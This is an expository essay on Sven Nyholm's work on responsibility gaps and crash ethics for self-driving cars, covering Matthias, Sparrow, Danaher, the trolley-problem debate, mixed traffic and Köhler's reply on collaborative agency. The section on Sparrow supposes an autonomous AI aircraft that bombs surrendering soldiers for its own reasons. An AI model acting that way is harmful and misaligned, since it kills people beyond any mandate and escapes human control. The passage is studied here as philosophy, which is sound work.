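# Sven Nyholm on responsibility gaps and the ethics of self-driving cars

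## What problems was Nyholm addressing, and which of this work dates from Utrecht?

Sven Nyholm is a philosopher at LMU Munich who works on the ethics of technology. He is best known for his writing on self-driving cars, meaning cars that do some or all of the driving themselves, whether or not a person has to supervise them. In that writing he addresses how engineers should program a car to behave when a collision is likely or unavoidable, and who is responsible once a car has hurt somebody. Neither problem was new when he took it up, and much of his argument responds to a few earlier papers.

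### Three crashes

Before 2016, crashes with self-driving cars were a minor matter. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) counts about twenty in 2015, and in each a human driver had bumped into the self-driving car.

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars drove into a bus in Mountain View, California. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. Nyholm (2017) opens *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* with this crash because Google, for the first time, took some of the blame. "We clearly bear some responsibility," the company wrote, and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles will do.

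In the second crash, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the man in the Tesla. The car was running on Autopilot, a set of functions that steer the car and control its speed, and its sensors had not picked out the white truck against a bright sky. Tesla expressed sympathy for the man's family but insisted, in the words Nyholm quotes, that the customer is "always in control and responsible". (According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a published reply to Nyholm, Tesla told customers to assume "control and responsibility", which sounds more like a condition of use than a judgment about who was responsible for a crash.) Tesla too promised better sensors. Nyholm takes that promise as a tacit admission that the product may have helped to cause the death, even though Tesla was denying legal and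 perhaps also moral responsibility for it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board adopted its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), two months after Nyholm's paper came out. According to *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*, in the trade magazine ISHN, the investigators attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on the automation. They added that Tesla's design had let the driver disengage from the task for long stretches. This spreads the causes over two drivers and a manufacturer, which goes well beyond Tesla's statement. Because the finding is about causes rather than fault, it does not settle who deserves blame.

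In March 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car when an experimental Uber vehicle struck her as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm had already published his main argument about responsibility, so he based it on the Google and Tesla cases. His later surveys mention Herzberg's death, including Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

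### Harm with nobody to answer for it

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and it seems that someone should be responsible, but no one fittingly is. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, a researcher at the University of Kassel. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

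Machines that learn upset the division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the going was, and uses those records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias thinks that cases like these will become more common, because a machine that learns while in use must try things out, and some of what it tries will go wrong. He also doubts that human supervision can help, because the machine often has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for anyone to follow.

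Matthias grants that blameless accidents are nothing new. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven rover in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. The worry is that a growing class of machines will routinely produce such harms, while people keep using the machines because they can't do without them.

Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar worry to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine makes no targeting error. It has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that prisoners are costly to guard, and a human who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then considers who could face that charge when a machine does the bombing.

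Sparrow begins with the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. His more important point is that an autonomous system, by definition, can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

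Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commanding officer for an autonomous weapon's decision. The officer does look like a better candidate for responsibility, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what those weapons do without determining it.

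The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Punishment requires that the punished party can suffer, and in a way that would move us to pity or remorse if we found we had punished the wrong one. He sees no prospect of that in any machine being planned. Robots of this kind would be like child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them but too little to be responsible for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons.

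Sparrow's conclusion does not cover existing weapons, which he says are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. He also says that human approval of each decision to use lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects military pressure to remove the human eventually. To apply his argument to the cars of 2016, one has to show that they had already passed the point he was worried about. Nyholm denies that they had, because he thinks such cars act in collaboration with the people who supervise them.

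### Taxes, insurance and the wish to punish

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, both then at LMU Munich, applied the question to cars. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), they assume fully autonomous cars that are safer than the average driver and ask who should pay when one crashes.

Making the manufacturer pay for everything might stop companies from developing the cars at all. More people would then die on the roads, since even a 5 per cent fall in road deaths would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. The philosopher Patrick Lin had objected that some of the people who die in self-driving cars would otherwise have lived, so introducing the cars trades some lives for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the relevant consideration is each person's risk at the time of the decision. Seat belts must also occasionally do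 more harm than good, but they are still in everyone's interest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that their reply works only if no identifiable group faces a higher risk than before.

Nyholm summarises them as holding that manufacturers should not be responsible for crashes, which slightly overstates their position. They want to limit manufacturers' liability but would keep it for a company that knowingly sells a car with a major safety defect.

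For Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whether the user could be responsible for failing to step in depends on whether stepping in is possible. German cars had roughly one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres, and someone with nothing else to do is unlikely to stay alert for an event rarer than that. Publicly blaming such a person for a death they had no real chance of preventing would be a kind of defamation. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as an interim arrangement, for as long as human attention reduces accidents. Tesla's Autopilot, which came with warnings to the driver to keep watching, seems to fit that interim arrangement much better than it fits their main argument.

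Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users impose a risk on others simply by sending a car onto the road, but they don't put the whole burden on the user whose car happens to crash. That user did the same as every other user and was unlucky. So they argue that all users should share the cost, through a tax or mandatory insurance that might depend partly on miles driven. This responsibility is financial and doesn't require anyone to have done something blameworthy.

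This would pay the victims. It gives them nobody to be angry with, and here the legal philosopher John Danaher found a further problem. A retribution gap, as Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), defines it, opens when people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish and there is no fitting target. He separates it from the question of compensation, which he thinks the law can handle with insurance funds or with strict liability (liability without proof of fault). His argument has six steps:

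1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to blame and punish that agent, or someone who answers for it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will want to blame robots, or those behind them, more often.
4. Neither the robots nor their manufacturers and programmers will be fitting targets.
5. If people seek a fitting target and none exists, there is a retribution gap.
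6. So the spread of robots will open retribution gaps.

Danaher bases the first step on psychology experiments. In these, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they fit the punishment to how blameworthy the person was rather than to what would deter others. He is pointing to a mismatch between what people want and what a defensible theory of punishment allows. He is not calling for a ban on robots or claiming that the gap urgently needs filling.

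A critic would challenge the fourth step. Danaher counts people as culpable if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, and a company or a user can meet any of these conditions. He also restricts the argument to robots that can do a great deal without human control, and he names manufacturers and programmers as the people behind the robot, but not a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. Nyholm still takes the gap seriously as an objection to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, because many people would find a tax or an insurance scheme a poor substitute for having somebody to punish.

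### The trolley problem

Nyholm came to the other problem, how a car should crash, through a philosophical puzzle about a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, but a large man is standing on a bridge above the line. Pushing him off would kill him, but it would stop the trolley and save the five. People typically judge the two cases very differently, even though both involve a choice between one death and five.

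The trolley problem is the question of why it seems permissible to kill one person to save several in some cases but not in others. Nyholm takes this definition from the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm. On their reading, the problem also covers cases without trolleys, such as that of a surgeon, who may not cut up one healthy patient to save five who need organs. Five years earlier, Nyholm had described the problem as explaining why people *respond* differently to the cases. That is closer to a question for psychologists, and answering it would not establish what is permissible.

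Suppose a self-driving car with five passengers is about to hit a heavy obstacle, and the only way to save them is to swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Or suppose the car has one passenger, and there are five people on the pavement. Human reactions are often too slow for the car to hand back control, so someone has to decide in advance what it will do. The rules for this are the car's crash algorithm. From about 2015, newspapers and academics presented the choice of a crash algorithm as a real-life trolley problem. Nyholm and his Eindhoven colleague Jilles Smids came to distrust the comparison, partly because real crashes involve uncertainty and legal responsibility.

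### Eindhoven, Utrecht, Munich

Nyholm wrote the best-known of these papers at Eindhoven University of Technology, not at Utrecht. His LMU Munich staff page, *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*, lists a doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2012, a research post in Cologne until 2015, and an assistant professorship at Eindhoven from 2015 to 2019. During the Eindhoven years he wrote the trolley paper with Smids, *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), as well as the 2017 paper on agency and the two-part survey of 2018. Readers could easily credit these papers to Utrecht by mistake, because its online repository holds a copy of the survey's second half, Nyholm's *The Ethics of Crashes with Self-Driving Cars: A Roadmap, II* (2018).

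Nyholm was at Utrecht University from 2019 to 2023, as an associate professor from 2022. His main work from those years is the book *Humans and Robots: Ethics, Agency, and Anthropomorphism* (2020). His overview chapter *Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars*, published in May 2022, revisits the trolley problem and responsibility for harm. His later chapter on the trolley problem came out in 2023, the year he changed universities, so the date alone does not show whether he wrote it at Utrecht.

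Nyholm also turned to the topic of praise while at Utrecht. On 4 February 2022 he gave a talk in Münster, "Rethinking Responsibility: Praise, Blame and Artificial Intelligence", and the timetable (University of Münster, *Artificial Decision-Making*, 2022) lists him as a speaker from Utrecht. In 2023 he co-wrote a short paper on credit and blame for work that people produce with generative AI.

In January 2023, the philosophy news site Daily Nous announced in *Nyholm from Utrecht to LMU Munich* that Nyholm would take up the Munich chair that summer. He was a professor there by 2 February 2024, when he gave the talk *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps, and Two Asymmetries between Praise and Blame*, continuing a subject he had started at Utrecht. MCML's *Research Group Sven Nyholm* lists his Munich publications since then, including a chapter on the future of human responsibility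 (2025) and an introductory book on the ethics of artificial intelligence (2026).

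## Does the trolley problem help decide how self-driving cars should crash?

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of how people want self-driving cars to crash, used an online game. Players saw a car that was about to kill someone and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one scenario, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

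Each session had thirteen of these accidents. The game varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, whether they were human, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each scenario combined several factors, so the researchers estimated how much each one changed the chance that players would spare a character, averaging over the others. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an old one. Players had weaker preferences for saving women over men and executives over homeless people. MIT News reported that most players would spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers.

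Among the roughly 490,000 players who answered questions about themselves, none of the six characteristics tested (age, sex, education, income, politics and religion) reversed any of the preferences. Countries differed, for instance in how strongly people favoured the young. People chose whether to play, so even a sample this large may not represent any country's population.

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason for asking the public, and don't claim that the majority must be right. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should crash, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and kept driving themselves. They compare the results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. Players agreed with the commission that humans come before animals, but the commission also forbids distinctions by age, and sparing the young was one of the players' strongest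 preferences. The researchers say policymakers may still side with the commission, but should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

This is a good reason to find out what people think but a weaker reason to program cars accordingly, partly because people want different things as buyers and as bystanders. Nyholm describes an earlier finding from the same team that people want their own car to protect them and everybody else's car to minimise total harm. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put the people inside first, which is what buyers seemed to want, but he took it back after an outcry. The philosopher John Harris objects more fundamentally that a society should settle questions of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons.

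### Three differences

Nyholm and Smids (2016) argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that trolley cases leave out much of what makes crash algorithms difficult. They criticized an early paper by the Moral Machine team, among other work.

Nyholm and Smids first compare who makes the decision and when. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot and may consider only a few facts. A crash algorithm is a plan that many people, including engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens, have to agree on in advance, and they can consider anything they think relevant. A human driver with a split second to choose is closer to the bystander at the switch than a programmer is. The timing may even affect which principle is right. Minimising the expected number of deaths seems more suitable as a policy than as a standard for judging a driver who panicked.

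Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, show why this difference matters by looking at how engineers train the cars. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should show unavoidable crashes. More crash data might improve what the car does in a crash but make it worse at ordinary driving, so that it crashes more often. A team that wanted to save as many lives as possible might therefore leave unavoidable crashes out of the training data. In some rare case its car might then hit five people instead of one, even though the team had followed its principle correctly. So engineers can't turn even a correct verdict about a single trolley case directly into an instruction for a car.

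Discussions of the trolley problem also tend to set responsibility aside. When students ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the footbridge, their teachers usually tell them to ignore the question. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks this makes trolley cases useless for real ethics, since the law forbids bystanders to touch railway switches and would hold them criminally responsible for any death they caused. Nyholm and Smids find that too harsh, because an unrealistic example can still serve a theoretical purpose. But people who put self-driving cars on the road have to settle who must make the cars safe and who will be held responsible for a crash.

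Nyholm says that Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen have since shown that responsibility also bears on whom the car should endanger. The people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one person has often caused the danger by being reckless, and it can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk. Suppose three drunk pedestrians stumble in front of a car carrying a mother and child, and the car can avoid the pedestrians only by swerving into a wall. The pedestrians outnumber the mother and child, but their part in causing the danger counts against them. The Moral Machine included a crude version of this factor by making some pedestrians jaywalkers. Courts often find it hard to determine fault even with months of evidence, and a real car would have to do so in a moment from its sensor data.

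### When the outcomes are only probable

The bystander in the trolley problem knows who will die, but a self-driving car has to rely on estimates. Nyholm and Smids describe a car that must either collide with an oncoming truck, endangering its five passengers, or swerve towards a pedestrian on the pavement. The car has no information about what the truck is carrying or whether its driver will brake at the last moment. It has only partial information about how slippery the road is and whether its passengers are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian might jump out of the way.

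An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that staying on course has a 10% chance of killing all five passengers and otherwise kills nobody, while swerving has a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian. Staying on course then leads to 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 expected deaths and swerving to 0.40 × 1 = 0.4, so a car that minimises expected deaths will swerve. But if the real chance of the fatal collision is 7%, staying on course leads to only 0.35 expected deaths, and the car should have done that instead. The two options are equal at 8%, so overestimating the risk by a little over two percentage points is enough to send the car onto the pavement by mistake.

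Better sensors would reduce such errors, but someone would still have to decide whether minimising expected deaths is the right goal. Nyholm and Smids point out that many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian if this would certainly kill him, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. They conclude that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, and that people do not practise reasoning about risk when they think about trolley cases.

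Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that the two kinds of case differ but denies that this makes trolley cases irrelevant. On the standard model of choice under risk, the car should pick the action with the highest expected value:

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to the world being in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Someone has to settle these moral values before anyone can calculate with them, and Keeling thinks trolley cases help with that, for instance by showing whether killing a person is worse than letting one die.

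Trolley cases could also change the decision in the invented example. Suppose they persuade the designers that killing an uninvolved pedestrian is twice as bad as letting a passenger die. Swerving then scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against 0.5 for staying on course, so the car should stay on course even at the original 10%. Any weight above 1.25 gives the same result.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, thinks designers can't settle the values first and add the risks afterwards. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city considers building a stadium and construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The council is deciding whether to build and how much to spend on safety, not whether to trade a life for football, and the risk is part of the moral question from the start. Keeling could offer some reply, because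 he defines outcomes broadly enough to include what kind of action someone performed. But a trolley case with certain deaths can't by itself show how much risk one person may impose on another, which is what the designers of a crash algorithm most need to know.

Basl and Behrends give a simpler reply. Philosophers can invent a trolley case in which the switch has an 80% chance of working, or in which a particular liability law applies. They are right, so uncertainty and responsibility can't rule out trolley-like thought experiments in general. But this is a weaker defense of the existing literature, which contains little about either.

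### Brakes, compromise and ideal gases

Davnall also argues that most of these dilemmas disappear when we consider how cars move. If an obstacle lies within a car's stopping distance, the car can only avoid it by swerving sharply for its speed, which can make it lose its grip on the road. On a crowded street, a car out of control is much more dangerous than one braking hard in a straight line. Since the car also lacks the detailed information that might justify that risk, it should brake. Davnall quotes a Google engineer who said in 2016 that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes".

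Davnall's solution covers a well-maintained car that is the only vehicle involved. It handles many popular examples, including the Moral Machine's failed brakes, since, as she notes, brake failures on modern cars are rare and the car should detect most of them in advance. It doesn't cover the oncoming truck, because braking won't stop the truck, and Davnall acknowledges that additional vehicles complicate matters.

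Johannes Himmelreich, another critic of the comparison, doubts that a car could face a real trolley choice. A car with enough control to choose is probably going slowly enough to avoid the dilemma altogether. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law describes fairly well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, trolley cases are meant to isolate what makes an action right or wrong.

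Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the crowd, or it could brake and let him hit them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, avoiding harm isn't all that matters, and engineers who say it is have made a moral mistake that crash data could not reveal.

The example is persuasive, but the comparison with gases is weak in one respect. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can independently check how far a moral judgment about an idealised crash holds for a real one. Some philosophers doubt the judgments about the idealised cases too, because decades of work on the trolley problem have produced no agreed principle that explains them. Keeling also makes a substantial concession by accepting that algorithms which take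 trolley cases as inputs and return instructions for the car are hopeless. He wants trolley cases only to inform the discussions in which designers decide what matters.

Himmelreich also makes a political argument. People disagree about moral principles, so a rule for everybody's cars should be a compromise that most of society can accept, but a trolley case only elicits one person's choice. Keeling answers that acceptance is necessary but not enough, since a society might agree on an immoral rule. He also treats Himmelreich as proposing to compute a rule from everyone's preferences. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich meant something looser, closer to John Rawls's idea of an agreement that people with different values can each support for their own reasons. On that reading, part of Keeling's reply doesn't address Himmelreich's proposal, and adding up votes from the Moral Machine wouldn't settle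 the matter. People would still use moral arguments to reach the agreement.

Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White defend the trolley literature in a different way. In the early papers by Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, they find distinctions that designers could use, especially between people who are involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. For example, someone in another car is involved, but someone at a café table on the pavement is not. It is less clear whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is involved. Still, the distinction goes beyond counting deaths, which answers the complaint that trolley cases reduce ethics to numbers. Foot and Thomson used the cases to argue against that reduction.

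### What Nyholm changed his mind about

In 2016 Nyholm and Smids concluded that the trolley literature was not the best place to look for help with crash algorithms, and perhaps not even a particularly good one. In his 2023 chapter, Nyholm says it is "almost impossible" for a comparison between the trolley problem and self-driving car crashes not to be useful. The comparison is directly useful if the trolley problem raises issues that matter for real cars. If not, it is indirectly useful, because working out where the two differ shows what matters about real crashes.

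Nyholm concedes very little by calling the trolley problem indirectly useful. Even a bad analogy is useful in that sense if someone explains carefully why it is bad, and he and Smids had already used the comparison this way in their 2016 paper. The larger change is that he now accepts some direct usefulness. He writes that "surely some of their arguments are sound", referring to Keeling, Hübner and White, and others, though he doesn't say which arguments. He still stands by the differences he and Smids found between trolley cases and real crashes. He rejects both relying on trolley cases alone and refusing to consider them at all. He wants ethicists to use several methods, including legal reasoning, and is happy for those who dislike trolley cases to leave them to their colleagues.

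Nyholm's pluralism is sensible, but it gives little guidance when the methods disagree. It doesn't establish which method should take priority if, for example, trolley cases support protecting the pedestrian, the law permits the swerve, and most survey respondents favour saving the five passengers.

### Mixed traffic

Unavoidable crashes are a small part of the risk on the road. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) points out that every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk by changing both the probability and the severity of a collision. Ethicists who discuss dilemmas treat the collision as certain and argue about its severity, while engineers concentrate on making it less likely. Much of that likelihood depends on how well cars and people predict each other's behaviour.

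Nyholm and Smids noted in 2016 that mixed traffic, in which self-driving cars and human drivers share the road, adds to the danger because the two have trouble communicating, and they took this up in a separate paper. Self-driving cars, they write, are designed to be as safe and efficient as possible and to follow the rules strictly, while people drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules. A self-driving car may therefore wait at a junction where the driver behind expects it to move, which helps to explain why people kept bumping into such cars in 2015. Human drivers can sort out a misunderstanding with a wave or a glance, but a self-driving car has to predict what people will do from their speed and position, and nobody yet knew exactly which of these signs indicate safe driving.

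One popular remedy was to make the cars drive more like people. A consultant to the Dutch government proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where most humans do. But the cars would then copy bad behaviour as well as harmless habits. Speeding is the clearest case, because it exposes others to more risk than the public has agreed to through its laws.

Another approach is to give up full automation and keep a person involved where human judgment works better. Nyholm and his co-author agree with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that it would be unfair to expect people to take over in the last moments before a crash, but think drivers could manage less demanding tasks.

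They thought others had neglected the option of making people drive more like self-driving cars, using speed limiters, alcohol locks and collision warnings. The obvious objection is that this restricts freedom, and a Canadian truck driver argued in court that a compulsory speed limiter violated his. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to endanger others by speeding, so the limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. Some legal theorists also see dignity in being trusted to apply the law to oneself, but drivers would still have plenty of other rules to apply. They also argue that, if self-driving cars prove much safer, anyone who keeps driving an ordinary car will have a duty to take extra precautions.

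That argument works best for drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists didn't choose to share the road with self-driving cars, and devices that track or nudge them would take away more than the ability to speed. Defenders of meaningful human control, a standard that requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons and someone to be responsible for what it does, raise this problem. They also trace the drawbacks of each approach to a lack of control. When a car copies human speeding, its designers have in effect changed the law without any public control over them. When a device forces people to obey, they lose control over their own conduct. A driver who must take over at short notice has only nominal control.

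They propose designing the whole traffic system around a decision about whose reasons it should respond to. At a zebra crossing, the cars would give way to a pedestrian by default and would override a driver who refused to stop. If the pedestrian was standing there just to hold up traffic, priority would pass to the people in the cars, who could honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian but could not run them down. This deals with the designers' power better than with the driver's loss of control, since the car can still overrule the driver at the crossing. The system would also have to tell a troublemaker from a frail person who has stopped halfway across, and they leave the question of how far a machine could do that to further research.

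## Does a self-driving car act on its own?

Much of the early writing on self-driving cars took for granted that the cars make decisions. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote that when somebody uses one, "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm argues that worries about responsibility gaps, including Sparrow's about killer robots, depend on treating machines as independent agents, and that this is a mistake about the cars people actually build. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

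1. Someone who uses a machine they can't predict or fully control can still be responsible for the harm it does.
2. So a machine opens a responsibility gap only if it is also an agent that acts independently of people.
3. A self-driving car is an agent, but it acts under the supervision of people who can stop it, take over from it or update it.
4. People also give the car its goals.
5. An agent that pursues other people's goals under their supervision is collaborating with them, not acting on its own.
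6. If only one party to such a collaboration is capable of responsibility, and that party started it and supervises it, then that party is responsible, even if the other does most of the work.
7. So people are responsible for what self-driving cars do, and the open question is which people.

Nyholm supports the first step with the example of a machine that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user knows it is dangerous and can't tell what it will do next. If it hurts someone, the machine's unpredictability hardly excuses the user.

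This seems right, but much depends on the user knowing about the danger. The owner of Matthias's robot pet presumably had no idea that it would learn to gallop. The example shows that unpredictability doesn't always remove responsibility. The second step depends on the stronger claim that unpredictability never removes it unless the machine is an independent agent, which Nyholm says only "seemingly" holds.

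### Four kinds of agency

To find out what sort of agent a car is, Nyholm looks at what it can do. He starts with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a robot that moves around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. He then distinguishes four kinds of agency, each of which an agent may have only within a limited domain such as traffic:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, as Pettit's robot does.
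- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules about what one may and may not do, like a footballer trying to score.
- Supervised agency is pursuing a goal within rules while an authority watches and can stop the agent or take over. The footballer has this too if there is a referee.
- Responsible agency is pursuing a goal within rules while also being able to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend it or change it.

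A self-driving car has basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination. It has principled agency because its engineers program it to follow traffic rules. Its agency is also supervised, either by a person in the car who can take over or by engineers who monitor how it performs and update it. But it doesn't have responsible agency, because it can't discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them.

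Nyholm's idea of supervision covers two different arrangements. A driver who is watching the road can stop the car before it hits something, whereas engineers who update the software after a crash only change what the car will do next time. If a car needs nobody on board to watch the road, the engineers may be its only supervisors, and they fit Nyholm's definition less well than the driver does.

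### Toys and leaves

Supervision alone doesn't amount to collaboration. Nyholm imagines a small child playing with toys while a parent watches. The parent could step in, but playing was the child's idea, so the child is acting individually. Then the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the child does it properly. Nyholm counts this as collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work, because the child is serving a goal that the parent set.

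It matters who set the goal because this changes what the supervision is for. A parent watching a child play only puts limits on something the child wants to do. A parent who has the child clear the garden is achieving the parent's own goal through the child, and supervises to make sure the work gets done.

A self-driving car always pursues goals that other people set, like the child with the rake. The traveller decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules. Nyholm concludes that the car can't act on its own, which makes it less independent than a small child, who sometimes can.

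### A bank robbery and two cars

Nyholm turns next to responsibility, with a case in which an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because he or she initiated and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

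Nyholm applies this to two cases. In the driver case, which he bases on the Tesla crash, a person supervises a car on autopilot while travelling in it, and would take over or give new instructions if needed. Nyholm holds this person responsible, as Tesla did. In the maker case, which resembles the Google crash, the car's makers monitor its performance and regularly update it so that it drives the way they think it should. Here he holds them mainly responsible.

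The maker case gets harder if the person in the car is an ordinary customer. The owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car collaborates with both. Nyholm offers five questions to ask instead of trying to settle who is responsible for what. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* challenges him on this point.

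The bank robbery comparison is weaker than it looks because the adult in it intends the wrong, whereas nobody sends a car to the grocery store in order to hit a cyclist. A closer comparison would be a child who swings the rake and injures a passer-by. We would still consider the parent's responsibility rather than the child's, but we would ask how closely the parent was watching and whether a child of that age should have had a rake. The parent wouldn't be to blame just for having set the goal.

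Nyholm limits his argument to machines that people can stop or update. If a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere and joined the fighting, he thinks there might be a genuine responsibility gap, and the same could happen if people lost control of an advanced robot.

### Köhler's reply

In *Instrumental Robots*, the philosopher Sebastian Köhler (2020) accepts that self-driving cars are agents, that their agency is supervised, and that Nyholm is right about who is responsible in the driver and maker cases. But he denies that the people and the cars are doing anything together.

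Two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. Philosophers usually explain the difference by saying that the people walking together have a shared intention. Köhler says that all accounts agree on this, which is a slight exaggeration. He then looks for an account of shared intention that a car could satisfy.

Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, so only beings that can have obligations can act together. Her account rules out cars, and presumably also the small child raking leaves, which is awkward for Nyholm because he cites her when he introduces the idea of acting together. John Searle's account also rules out cars, because he thinks that acting together requires a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend", and that this kind of intention is a basic feature of biological creatures.

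Nyholm's best chance, Köhler thinks, is the account of Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford who explains shared intentions in terms of ordinary individual ones. Suppose that Anna and Ben are driving home. As Köhler states the account, they have a shared intention to do so if and only if:

1. Anna intends that they drive home, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do this because of both of these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh. (If Anna plans to take the motorway and Ben the coast road, their plans don't mesh yet.)
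3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

The driver case doesn't have to meet the first condition. The person may intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends to drive to a certain address. The car would do its job just as well if neither intended that the two of them drive home together. The second and third conditions build on the first, so if it isn't met, they aren't either. Köhler leaves open whether someone could build a machine that meets all three, but he expects that most machines won't, because they don't need to.

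Nyholm could answer that he means collaboration in which one party is in charge, but Bratman designed his account for other cases. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), Bratman includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher. His account would also exclude the parent and child in the garden.

Köhler therefore considers the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account. Shapiro's account requires that the parties share an intention in Bratman's sense and that one of them has authority over the other in the activity. Both must intend that the subordinate adopt the orders and adjust their own plans to fit, and both must know this. Only the subordinate has to adjust for the plans to mesh. But the subordinate must still intend that they act together, so the driver case fails for the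 same reason as before.

Shapiro (2011) has a less demanding view, on which people can take part in a large venture without being committed to its aim. *Massively Shared Agency* begins with a passage from Marx about wage labourers, whose separate jobs fit together only because of a plan the capitalist drew up. This seems closer to what a car does, but Köhler replies that Shapiro still requires the participants to accept a shared plan, and nothing in the driver case requires the car to accept one. Nyholm could say that the car accepts the plan by following it. But if that is enough, it is hard to see how collaborating with a car differs from using one.

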